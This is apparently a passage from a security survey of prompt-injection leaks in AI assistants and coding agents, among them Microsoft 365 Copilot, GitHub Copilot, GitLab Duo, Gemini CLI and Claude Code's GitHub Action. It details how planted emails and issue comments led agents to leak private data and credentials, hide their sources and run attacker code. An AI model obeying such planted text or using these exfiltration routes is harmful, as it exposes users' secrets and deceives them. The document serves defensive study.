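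The term "zero-click" is slightly inaccurate, since the recipient has to ask Copilot a question. The question can be an ordinary one, and the researchers who found the attack wrote a long email touching on many common office topics so that many different questions would retrieve it.

Microsoft had four defences in place. It ran a classifier that tried to detect prompt injections before they reached the model, removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies, removed outside images, and set a content security policy on the page that displayed the replies.

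The classifier missed the email because it was worded like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. Ravia considers such messages inherently difficult to detect. Ordinary office emails often ask people to gather information, so a classifier that blocked all such requests would make Copilot useless for email.

The link filter failed because it recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, which has several. The program that displayed the reply recognised the others as well, so it turned text that the filter had let through into a working link.

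The limit on images had the same gap because Markdown images use nearly the same syntax as links and went through the same filter, so one mistake defeated both of Microsoft's defences.

In principle, someone could have listed every form of link that the chat page would accept, but this can take much more work than it sounds. A filter is only reliable if it reads text exactly as the program it protects does.

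The content security policy stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it allowed more than two dozen domains or groups of domains, many belonging to large Microsoft services. The researchers looked among these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another in Teams, built for previewing links, required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

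Copilot normally lists the documents it used for an answer, which might have revealed the attack. The email included an instruction for its reader not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it.

The browser and then the Teams service acted as deputies here, and neither could detect that the address contained private information. Ravia similarly compares the attack to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected files. Aim Labs calls the pattern an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

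### How Microsoft fixed EchoLeak

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, says Microsoft began fixing it in stages that spring and finished in May. The changes were on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

Reddy and Gujral describe two reported changes. Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and organisations can stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. The second change makes Copilot less useful, because users sometimes ask about outside emails.

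EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the security industry's standard severity scale, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Its official record, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, categorises it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that a downstream component will use. This category is older than language models and covers many kinds of injection flaw. Ravia thinks indirect prompt injection is the better label.

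How people label EchoLeak affects where they look for a remedy. If it is a prompt injection, the obvious remedy is a better classifier or a model that is harder to fool. (Aim sold products of this kind, so it may have had a commercial interest in that label.) If it is a failure to neutralise output, the remedy is a better link filter and a shorter list of permitted domains. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second gives developers a task they could finish.

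Reddy and Gujral also chart which defences would have stopped which steps of the attack. They expect separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt to make the model less likely to obey the email, but not to stop the leak by itself. They rate a strict content security policy and an image proxy that accepts only signed addresses more highly. These ratings are reasoned guesses, since they state that they ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests".

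Willison and Ravia disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Ravia argues that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only limited kinds of data. The difference matters because an employee can avoid a suspicious web page more easily than an unopened email. However, EchoLeak sent data out by the same route that Microsoft had closed in Bing Chat two years before.

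### Leaks through trusted services

The protection a content security policy provides depends on which domains it allows. In each of the leaks below, the browser sent its request to an allowed service, which passed the request on.

| Leak and product | What the victim did | Service that passed the request on | When the vendor fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Teams link previews | May 2025 |
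| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat | Asked about a proposed code change | GitHub's image proxy | August 2025 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link to a Microsoft site | Bing image search | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak (image route), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Bing | Between September and November 2026 |

**CamoLeak.** GitHub Copilot Chat answers questions about code on GitHub's website, with the same access as the user who asks. Anyone who proposes a change to a project can describe it and hide parts of the description from readers. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that in June 2025 one of the company's researchers hid instructions in such a description. When another user asked Copilot about the change, it followed the instructions and searched that user's private code.

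GitHub's policy blocked images from outside domains. Because many project pages include such images, GitHub runs Camo, a proxy server that fetches them and passes them on. Camo accepts only addresses that carry GitHub's cryptographic signature. A model can't forge the signature, so it can't create a new valid address that contains stolen text.

The researcher got around this by obtaining signed addresses in advance for a set of invisible pictures, one for each letter and symbol. This was possible because GitHub signs the address of any picture that someone puts on a page. Copilot then displayed the pictures in an order that spelled out the private text, and the researcher's server recorded the order of the requests.

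None of these addresses contained a secret, and a filter could have checked each one and correctly found that GitHub had signed it. This counts against Reddy and Gujral's high rating of signed proxies, at least where outsiders can get addresses signed.

In the demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an unfixed vulnerability from a private project. The researcher also had it search a victim's code for cloud-service keys. Legit Security rates the Copilot flaw 9.6 for severity. GitHub had fixed it by 14 August 2025, this time by no longer displaying any images in Copilot Chat. This blocks every leak that depends on loading an image there, and users lose little because a coding assistant rarely needs to show pictures.

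**SearchLeak.** Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that required the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link's address included a search query written by the attacker, which Copilot's enterprise search treated as an instruction. It arrived as the user's own request, so the search results contained no malicious email or document for a classifier to find.

Microsoft had a filter that made any HTML in the reply display as plain text, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. Chat windows show a reply piece by piece as it arrives, so the browser had already loaded the image by the time the filter neutralised it.

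The page's policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address it is given. Bing was already on the copy of Copilot's allowlist that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had dealt with EchoLeak by then, but another service on the same list could be used in a similar way.

In Varonis's example, the leaked text was the subject line of an email containing a login code. Varonis points out that fixing any one of the three weaknesses would have stopped the attack. It advises developers to sanitise replies while displaying them, and to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaking data.

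Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, states that the company had fully fixed the flaw and that nobody had exploited it. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. The score is low partly because the victim has to click, and CVSS scores are lower for flaws that require the victim to act.

Varonis had found the same trick with links in the consumer version of Copilot and called it Reprompt. Varonis was surprised that the trick also worked in the enterprise product. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

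**ReLeak.** On 3 December 2026, Aim's researchers, who now work as Cato AI Labs at the security company Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each begins with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while handling a legitimate request.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes leaks that send data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot runs. The image leak goes through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox, or isolated environment, that blocked outgoing traffic from the code, but the block failed.

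Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers who found them as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. The researchers sell protection against such attacks, so they are unlikely to say that the problem is under control. Still, they found three new ways to get data out of Copilot, even though Microsoft had every reason to look for them first.

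### Products that still loaded outside images

Bypassing GitHub's and Microsoft's policies took some skill, but other products remained vulnerable to attacks much closer to the 2023 attack on Bing Chat.

In August 2025, Rehberger reported that two coding assistants, Amp and Cline, could leak data through images. These assistants read a developer's files, which often contain passwords and keys for other services, as well as text from strangers, including documentation and other people's code. Amp's makers had fixed their leak before Rehberger described it publicly, but Cline's had not.

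In December 2025, PromptArmor, the security company that had reported the Slack AI leak, reported another in HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat product. The data again leaked through a Markdown image in the model's reply.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* is about Rovo, an assistant that works across Atlassian's task-tracking and document-sharing products. The main route for sending data out was Rovo's tool for opening web addresses, rather than the chat window. Planted instructions could cause Rovo to send out private material through this tool without the user's approval. Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent this, although an administrator might reasonably expect it to.

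Rovo also displayed Markdown images, which provided a second way to send the data out. Preventing the leak would therefore require both blocking images in the chat window and restricting the tool.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the company and opened a case. PromptArmor made further enquiries for more than two months but received no other reply, and Rovo was still vulnerable. PromptArmor then published its findings to warn users.

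Atlassian did fix another Rovo leak, RovoBlast, which *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) described that August. Like SearchLeak, RovoBlast started with a specially made link. PromptArmor's findings were reported separately, so the RovoBlast fix doesn't show that Atlassian has addressed them.

PromptArmor reports finding image leaks in several other products, including OpenAI's Codex, OpenAI's API logs and the email service Superhuman. It calls insecure image display a "well-known vector", yet companies with large security teams keep releasing products with this flaw. One likely reason is that displaying Markdown is the default way to make a reply look good, and the danger appears only when someone, perhaps on a different team and months later, connects the chat window to private data.

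### Whether attackers use these leaks

These accounts describe thefts only by researchers. Microsoft says nobody exploited EchoLeak or SearchLeak, and Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak.

Victims would have trouble noticing these attacks, though. An EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a broken image, and Copilot did not mention the email that caused it. In PromptArmor's test of Rovo, a user who later reopened the chat saw sensible suggestions about tasks and no sign of the attack. The number of complaints from victims would therefore be very weak evidence of how often these attacks happen.

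Every EchoLeak request sent without a click had to pass through a Microsoft service, and every CamoLeak request had to pass through GitHub's proxy, so both companies could in principle search their own records for suspicious traffic. When a browser contacts the attacker's server directly, as in the Bing Chat test, the vendor has no such record. A vendor's assurance that nobody exploited a flaw is therefore more credible when the requests passed through its own systems, provided that it kept the records and checked them.

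We also can't estimate from these reports what share of products have the flaw, because researchers choose well-known targets and rarely publish accounts of products that withstood their attacks. Microsoft 365 Copilot appears here so often partly because so many businesses use it and a leak in it makes news. Vendors may also find and fix leaks without telling anyone.

The reports are good evidence that the mistake is easy to make. Companies with different models, products and engineers have made it independently since 2023, and Microsoft and GitHub each had to fix it more than once.

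In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the "first real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system. The flaw did exist in a production system, but the only people known to have exploited it are the researchers who reported it.

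## Case reports: commands and mentions in comments and chat

On GitHub and GitLab, people report bugs and describe tasks in issues, and propose code changes in pull requests, which GitLab calls merge requests. AI agents now read and write there too, often with more permissions than the strangers whose comments they read.

### Text that acts once someone posts it

GitLab's quick actions work in descriptions as well as comments. `/move` transfers an issue to another project along with all its comments, including internal notes, so GitLab advises users to check for sensitive material first. `/page` starts the escalation process for an incident. One comment can contain several commands, and GitLab's example starts automated tests and then merges the change. GitLab checks the role of the account that saves the text.

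That check has failed at least once. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11989* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a GitLab flaw that let a logged-in attacker run unauthorised quick actions by putting commands in certain descriptions. GitLab fixed it in October 2025, and the record rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. This was purely a parser failure, and the record doesn't mention AI.

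GitHub's closing keywords are easy to write by accident because they look like ordinary English. If a pull request's description contains "Fixes #10", merging the request into the project's default branch closes issue 10. According to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*, other forms of "fix" work the same way, as do forms of "close" and "resolve". Linking the two by hand in the sidebar requires write permission. The guide states no such requirement for typing a keyword, but the keyword has no effect until someone merges the request.

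An outsider can therefore write the command, but a maintainer has to trigger it by merging, and is probably thinking about the code at that point. According to older GitHub documentation, a link to an issue in a different project works only if the person who merges has permission to close that issue.

An agent that drafts pull requests will often write phrases like "fix #10". The documented syntax is a keyword and a number, with no exception for negation, so "This doesn't fix #10" would apparently also count as a command to close the issue. Anyone who notices the mistake can have the issue reopened. According to GitHub, a comment can also mark an issue as a duplicate with the words "Duplicate of" and a number.

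Mentions have the weakest check, since anyone who can comment can use one to notify another user. Some mentions also start an agent. Claude Code's GitHub Action runs Anthropic's programming agent inside GitHub's automated jobs, and by default it looks for "@claude" anywhere in a comment. The action then checks whether the commenter has write access. On GitLab, the command `/request_review @GitLabDuo` requests a review from GitLab's AI assistant.

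| Text | When it takes effect | Whose permission counts |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab quick action, such as `/merge` | When someone saves the text | The account that saves it |
| GitHub closing keyword, such as "Fixes #10" | When someone merges the change | The person who merges |
| Slash command for a project's own bot | When the bot reads the comment | Whoever the bot's developers decide to check |
| Mention of a person | When someone posts it | Nobody's, beyond the right to comment |
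| Mention of an agent, such as `@claude` | When someone posts it | By default, the commenter's |

### Why the agent's account matters

Suppose a project lets its AI reviewer merge changes. A stranger who can't merge anything posts a comment that leads the reviewer to end its reply with a merge command. The platform merges the change because it checks the reviewer's permissions, not the stranger's.

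Many GitHub projects require a second person to approve a change before anyone merges it. Even before GitHub had AI agents, a user could get around this rule by having an automated job approve the change, since the job's approval counted as somebody else's. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left the old behaviour on by default so that existing jobs wouldn't break.

When its own AI agent, Copilot's coding agent, proposes a change, GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). The project's workflows (its automated jobs) may have access to passwords and other secrets, so they don't run on the change until a person approves them. This delays the tests that would show whether Copilot's code works, so since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn the requirement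 off.

GitLab's agents use a human's identity, according to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*. The chat assistant acts as the person using it, who must approve each tool call that writes something. Agents that run unattended in GitLab's automated jobs combine a service account with the identity of the person who started them, and have that person's access within one top-level group of projects. Nobody approves their individual actions, but a sandbox limits what they can reach.

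This arrangement depends on GitLab correctly recording who started the agent. In May 2026, GitLab patched a serious flaw, CVE-2026-4868, that under certain conditions let one user run some AI workflows under another user's identity, according to Cyber Security News. The error was in how GitLab identified the user, so the flaw would have mattered even if the model never followed planted instructions.

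### GitHub's rule against loops

An automated job that posts a comment could start a second job that reads comments, and that job's reply could start the first one again. GitHub's main protection against such loops is a limit on `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a credential it gives each workflow. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* says that most events caused with this token do not start new workflows. If a job uses the token to label an issue, a second workflow that normally runs on labelled issues will not run.

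There are two exceptions. Two types of event exist specifically to start workflows, and they always start them. Opening or updating a pull request also creates new runs, but they wait until someone with write access approves them. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) introduced this second exception in June. Before then, workflows didn't run on these pull requests at all, so people could accidentally merge changes that had never been through the project's tests.

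The rule depends on which credential a job uses, not on whether a machine wrote the text. A job can instead use a personal access token, which carries a human user's authority, or a token belonging to a GitHub App, an add-on with its own account. Events caused with either token start workflows as usual, and GitHub recommends these tokens to developers who want one workflow to start another.

AI agents often fall outside the rule for this reason. Claude Code's GitHub Action uses the token of Anthropic's GitHub App unless the developer supplies another, so its comments should be able to start other workflows. Whether a second agent then responds depends on that agent's own checks.

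As a side effect, the rule stops an agent that posts with `GITHUB_TOKEN` from starting a more powerful workflow by writing its slash command in a comment, even if an attacker controls every word. But the rule limits only new workflow runs, so it doesn't restrict what an attacker can do in the current one. It also doesn't cover notifications, closing keywords or bots that run elsewhere.

In July 2026, GitHub also began holding workflow runs in public projects if it identifies the runs as potentially malicious. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that someone with write access must approve each held run while logged in to GitHub's website. A comment can't approve a run, no matter who wrote it.

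### Slash commands written by agents

There is little public evidence about agents writing slash commands that a platform then runs. The best comes from GitLab's developers, who noticed the danger while planning a tool that would let an agent post comments.

GitLab's *Add CreateWorkItemNote tool* warns that free-form comments could trigger quick actions, which are commands such as `/merge` and `/close`. It requires the tool to reject any comment containing one, and notes that the tool for commenting on merge requests already did this. GitLab's *Agent tools*, a list for people who build their own agents, now marks five tools "Quick actions are not supported". Other tools that write text have no such note, though this doesn't show that they would run a command.

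GitLab does let its agents close merge requests, through another tool on the same list that can also change the target branch. That tool makes its changes openly, so a developer can withhold it and a user can see what they are approving. A quick action at the end of a long comment would appear only as a request to post a comment, and a busy user could easily approve it without reading the last line.

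The risk is known and a precaution exists, but there is no well-documented attack. The precaution may be working. Attackers may also have little use for slash commands, because in most of the disclosed cases the agent had more powerful tools.

### GitLab Duo

GitLab Duo, GitLab's AI assistant, reads everything on a page, including comments by strangers, before answering a question about it. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* reported in May 2025 that Duo would follow instructions in descriptions, comments, commit messages and source code. Such instructions led Duo to recommend a malicious software package and present a dangerous link as safe. An attacker could hide the instructions from people, for example by writing them in white text.

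Duo could also leak private code because it has the same access as the user asking the question. In the demonstration, a user asked about a file in a public project. Instructions hidden in the file made Duo fetch code from one of the user's private projects and leak it through an image address.

In this case, a downstream parser did act on the agent's output. The agent wrote an HTML image tag, which the browser parsed, and it read the code with the user's authority. Comments and code served only to deliver the prompt injection. Willison's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* calls it another example of the classic image leak.

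Duo's chat window cleaned its replies with DOMPurify, a widely used program that removes dangerous HTML. DOMPurify is very good at removing code that would run in the browser, but by default it keeps images, forms and links because most web pages need them. As in SearchLeak, the window also converted each reply to HTML before the reply was complete.

Legit Security told GitLab about the problem on 12 February 2025 and gave no severity score. GitLab confirmed both the HTML flaw and the prompt injection. Its patch stopped Duo from displaying tags, such as images and forms, that point to domains outside gitlab.com.

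A second Duo flaw, CVE-2025-6945, involved reviews that a user requests by mentioning `@GitLabDuo` in a merge request. It had no such parser failure. rogerace (2025), in *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request*, found that earlier comments in the same discussion, including those by outsiders, could change how Duo wrote the review.

Discussions often link to confidential issues. An outsider learns little from such a link, but Duo could look up the issue's title when an authorised user asked for the review. A hidden comment could make Duo include the title in its review, which anyone could read if the project was public. In rogerace's tests, Duo did not look up or reveal the title without the hidden comment.

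The mention worked as intended, because the person who wrote it wanted a review. The agent then read hostile text and used the requester's access to answer it. The leak occurred when the platform displayed the review as ordinary text, so filtering slash commands or images out of the review would not have prevented it.

OSV's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.5 but classifies it as command injection, a category normally used for text that a program wrongly runs as a command. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 18.3.6, 18.4.4 and 18.5.2.

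GitLab had closed an earlier report about the trick used to hide the comment, without treating it as a vulnerability. rogerace thought this was fair, because at the time the trick could only make part of a comment invisible. It became a security problem once an agent was reading the text that people couldn't see.

### PromptPwnd

Popular projects receive more issues than their maintainers can easily sort, so many use an AI agent to sort them. When someone opens an issue, a workflow puts its title and text into the agent's prompt. In December 2025, the security company Aikido described how attackers could exploit this setup and named the pattern PromptPwnd.

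Daelman's main example in *PromptPwnd* is Google's project for Gemini CLI, a programming agent. The agent that sorted the project's issues had a key for Google's AI service, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. It could also run a few shell commands, including one for editing issues.

Aikido tested this on a private copy of the project with test credentials. Hidden instructions in an issue made the agent write its credentials into the text of that issue. In a public project, the attacker could have read them on the issue page.

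Google's workflow stored the issue's text in environment variables, a standard way to keep the shell from interpreting a stranger's text as a command. This protected the shell, but the model still received the text and followed the instructions in it. This is an example of the distinction David C drew between databases and language models.

The attack depended on the agent reading hostile text. The model output a command to edit an issue, and the harness, which had permission to run it, did so correctly. The authority came from the credentials the workflow had given the agent. Filtering the agent's output might still have helped if the filter recognised credentials, but banning commands in comments would not have.

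Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman gives no severity score but says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders can't easily check that figure because many of the affected projects remain unnamed, and Aikido sells a scanner for such problems.

By default, the GitHub actions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only when someone with write access triggers them, although each has a setting that removes this limit. Daelman recommends removing agents' ability to write to issues and pull requests, which is safe but prevents them from doing much of the work maintainers want from them.

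### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published similar attacks on agents from three vendors. The attacks' name, "Comment and Control", plays on "command and control", the usual term for the servers attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. These attacks need no such server, because GitHub carries the instructions to the agent and the stolen credentials back to the attacker.

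The table follows SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | Text it read | What the attack achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Ran commands and revealed credentials in a review finding or job log | Rated it critical, blocked one tool and paid $100 |
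| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | Obtained a full API key | Added warnings to the agent's instructions and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A comment hidden in an issue | Got past a filter for secrets and a network firewall | Called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |

The first two attacks could start without any action by the victim because a workflow automatically passed the text to the agent. In the Copilot attack, the victim had to assign the issue to the agent.

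A firewall around an agent can block traffic to an attacker's server, but it has to allow traffic to GitHub for the agent to do its job. If the project is public, the attacker can read any stolen text the agent posts there. Attackers therefore don't need to find an allowed service that will pass a request on, as they had to in the image leaks.

All three attacks depended on the agent reading hostile text, and none required a platform to mistake a comment for a command. The agents used their own tools, with the credentials in their workflows, and posted ordinary comments that contained someone's password or key.

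The fixes were weak. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added warnings but left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic's change would require a different attack text, Guan said, but left the agent with more access than a reviewer needs. Guan didn't attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so the criticism of it is based only on its design.

VibecodedThis reported in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* that none of the vendors published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Companies use CVEs to find out which of their software needs updating. Anthropic had rated the flaw critical, but a project that kept using an old version may never have learned that it was vulnerable.

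### Claude Code's GitHub Action

Strangers could post on a project that used Claude Code's GitHub Action, but the action was meant to let only people with write access trigger the agent. This mattered because by default the agent could change the project's code and workflows. RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the check exempted any account whose name ended in "[bot]".

That ending marks a GitHub App. The exception was based on the assumption that an administrator had installed the app and therefore trusted it. But anyone can create a GitHub App, and an app can open an issue in any public project, even one where it isn't installed. A stranger could therefore use an app to give the agent instructions that it would have refused to read from the stranger's personal account.

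The action has two modes. The mode that responds to mentions also checked that a human account had triggered it, but the mode for automated tasks did not, which made the attack possible. The ending of the account's name showed what kind of account had opened the issue, but not who controlled it or what it could do in the project.

Once the agent was reading the attacker's text, the attacker could trick it into revealing credentials that prove a workflow's identity. Anthropic's server exchanges those credentials for a token that can change the project's code. A similar workflow ran in the project where Anthropic develops the action, so an attacker could have inserted malicious code into the action and reached other projects that use it.

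In this case, too, an agent read hostile text, but the model was only part of the problem. A permission check in ordinary code returned the wrong result before the model received any input.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human account in both modes. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 for them. The related fixes took until April, partly because RyotaK kept finding ways around them.

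One of these fixes concerned an example workflow that Anthropic published. It let anyone trigger the agent to sort issues, which Anthropic's own documentation called risky, and many projects copied it. An attacker could use the workflow to obtain a token that could only edit issues, but that was enough to change a trusted person's issue after they posted it and before a more powerful agent read it.

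The permission check would pass because a trusted person had opened the issue, even though the text was no longer theirs. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger. It also no longer publishes a summary of each run by default, which had been one way the token could leak.

In February 2026, attackers exploited a similar setup at Cline, which makes a programming assistant. According to *AI Agent Prompt Injection in GitHub Actions* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026), they planted instructions in an issue's title and stole a token for publishing Cline's software. They then released an unauthorised version, available for about eight hours, that installed a separate AI agent on users' computers. Unlike the image leaks, this was an attack by outsiders on real users, and it could easily have installed something more harmful.

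Later that month, an autonomous bot searched for misconfigured workflows at Microsoft, Datadog and other organisations. It tried to mislead a Claude-based reviewer with a doctored configuration file, but the reviewer recognised the attempt and refused to comply. One refusal isn't much evidence about how often such attacks fail, but it shows that agents can recognise hostile text.

Microsoft found a separate flaw in the same action. Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox that had no access to the agent's secrets, but the tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox. Hostile text in an issue or comment could lead the agent to read its own API key and reveal it. GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets missed the key because the agent had altered it slightly. Microsoft reported the flaw, which has no published severity score, on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked the tool from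 reading the sensitive files on 5 May.

Microsoft had started investigating after it saw injection attempts in public projects. In one, an issue presented as a feature request led an agent to propose a change that added hidden code to a documentation page. If someone had merged the change, the code would have run in readers' browsers and sent their login tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on a copy of the real project.

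This attack would have required the agent to follow the stranger's instructions and browsers to then run what it wrote, using each visitor's own login. The maintainer's review came between those two steps, which is a good reason not to let agents merge their own changes.

RyotaK has reported about 50 ways to get around Claude Code's permission system and advises projects not to let untrusted users trigger the agent. GitHub has since designed Agentic Workflows so that an agent that reads strangers' text doesn't have access to the credentials that can change a project.

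### Accidents without an attacker

The accidents on record are much milder. GitLab's *Duo Developer posts "test" comments when replying in threads* describes an agent that had trouble posting long, formatted replies. It posted short test comments to check whether posting worked, then sent the real replies a few seconds later. It couldn't delete the test comments, so in one case a person had to deal with them. GitLab's investigation found that in one run the agent had never opened the instructions for the tool it was using.

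Developers also expect loops. GitHub warns that recursive workflows can run up costs, and Anthropic's fix for the "[bot]" flaw includes a code comment that checking for a human account "prevents bot-triggered loops". But detailed public reports of AI agents triggering each other through mentions, or notifying a whole company by accident, are scarce. People may just delete the comments, apologise and change a setting without publishing a report.

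## Case reports: tool calls, generated code and terminal output

In most of the GitHub attacks, the damage came through tool calls that the harness ran as its developers intended. In other cases, the fault is in the software around the model. The program that reads a call, or the tool that receives it, may run part of the text as code when it should be only a value, such as a city or a number.

### From "Action:" lines to marked calls

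Early agents had no special format for tool calls. The developer's prompt asked the model to write in a fixed layout, something like this:

```
Thought: I need the forecast for the picnic.
Action: get_weather
Action Input: Paris
```

The harness searched the reply for a line that began with "Action:", took the rest of that line as the tool's name and took the next line as its input. It ran the tool and added the result under the heading "Observation:". Models would often keep writing and invent an observation, so the harness had to stop generation when they wrote "Observation:".

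*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a chatbot that used LangChain to query a database. LangChain prompted the model to complete a template, extracted the SQL query from the result and ran it. The chatbot could read and change every table, although the web visitors who typed the questions had no direct access to the database.

This kind of pattern matching breaks easily. A model summarising a tutorial about agents could write a line starting with "Action:", which the harness couldn't distinguish from a real request. A real request might also never run if the model formatted it slightly wrong.

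Newer models learn in training to put each tool call between markers. The text between the markers is often JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris", "days": 2}}
```

Other formats put the function's name in one tag and each argument in its own tag. Either way, a serving program such as vLLM finds the markers and converts the text between them into a typed object.

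### One call from text to forecast

If the model writes the call above, several programs handle it before anyone sees the forecast. Each program in the table interprets the text again.

| Program | What it does | What it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call parser | Finds the markers and cuts out the text between them | Takes a quoted example for a real call |
| JSON parser | Turns that text into a name and typed values | Takes a number for text, or the reverse |
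| Harness | Parses the object that the serving program sends, then calls the named function | Takes plain data for an instruction to itself |
| Weather function | Puts the city into a web address | Lets punctuation in the city's name change the address |
| Tokeniser | Converts the forecast into tokens for the model | Turns look-alike text into a control marker |
| Chat window or terminal | Displays the model's final reply | Obeys codes that it should have displayed |

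"Paris" passes through these programs safely because it contains nothing that any of them treats as special. Passing a check at one stage is little evidence that text will be safe at the next, and even a strict schema guarantees only that the city is a string.

### Markers that ordinary text can imitate

A tokeniser converts text into the numbered tokens a model reads. Many models reserve a few of these tokens as control markers, which signal things like the start of a tool call or the end of the user's turn. Each marker also has a written form for developers to use, usually a word or two inside unusual brackets.

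The written form of a control marker causes trouble if the tokeniser converts it into the reserved number wherever it appears. A web page could then contain a real control marker, and the model might mistake the rest of the page for a new message from the user. It is safer for the application to insert the reserved numbers itself and encode all outside text as ordinary characters, so that a marker written on a web page becomes several ordinary tokens. The model may still mistake the written marker for a real one because they look similar, but it receives them as different tokens.

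A similar problem can occur in the model's output when a model explains its own tool-call format and spells out a marker in ordinary tokens. A parser that compares token numbers can tell this text from the real marker, but the two look identical once the serving program has converted the output into characters. Some formats use tags made entirely of ordinary characters, so they have no reserved token number to compare.

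The false call that a Cursor user reported produced only an error because the tool didn't exist, but people mostly ask about tools that do. If the parser mistakes an example that uses a real tool for a call, the harness may run it, and the example may also vanish from the reply. If someone asks how an agent deletes a file, the harness could delete a real file and the explanation could be missing its example.

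Quoted syntax can also break a genuine call. For example, an agent might save a manual that quotes the closing marker from the agent's own tool-call format. A parser that searches for the closing marker before reading the JSON would stop at the quoted one, and the call would fail or save only part of the manual.

### Model output that Python ran

Python has two functions, `exec` and `eval`, that run text as code. They are convenient, but the code they run can do anything the surrounding program can. Three well-known flaws came from using them on a model's output.

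The oldest case is in LLMMathChain, a LangChain component for answering maths questions. Language models were poor at arithmetic in 2023, so it was reasonable to hand the sums to a program. The task needed only a calculator, but the component used `exec`, which can run any code and had access to the application's files and passwords. OSV's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023) records that a prompt injection could therefore execute arbitrary code, and rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. It affected versions up to 0.0.131, and GCVE's *PYSEC-2023-18* (2023) lists 0.0.132 as the fixed version.

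Vanna.AI is a Python library that turns plain-English questions into database queries. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), by the security company JFrog, reports a vulnerability in how Vanna produced charts, which was more serious than the SQL injection JFrog had expected to find. After running a query, Vanna prompted a language model to write Python code to chart the results, then ran that code with `exec`. The prompt included the user's question, so whoever wrote the question could influence the code.

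Vanna's charts were on by default, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) warns that passing outside input to the library's main question-answering function with charts on allows remote code execution. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) rates the severity at 8.1. Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog by publishing a hardening guide, a weak remedy because it protects only applications whose developers read and follow it.

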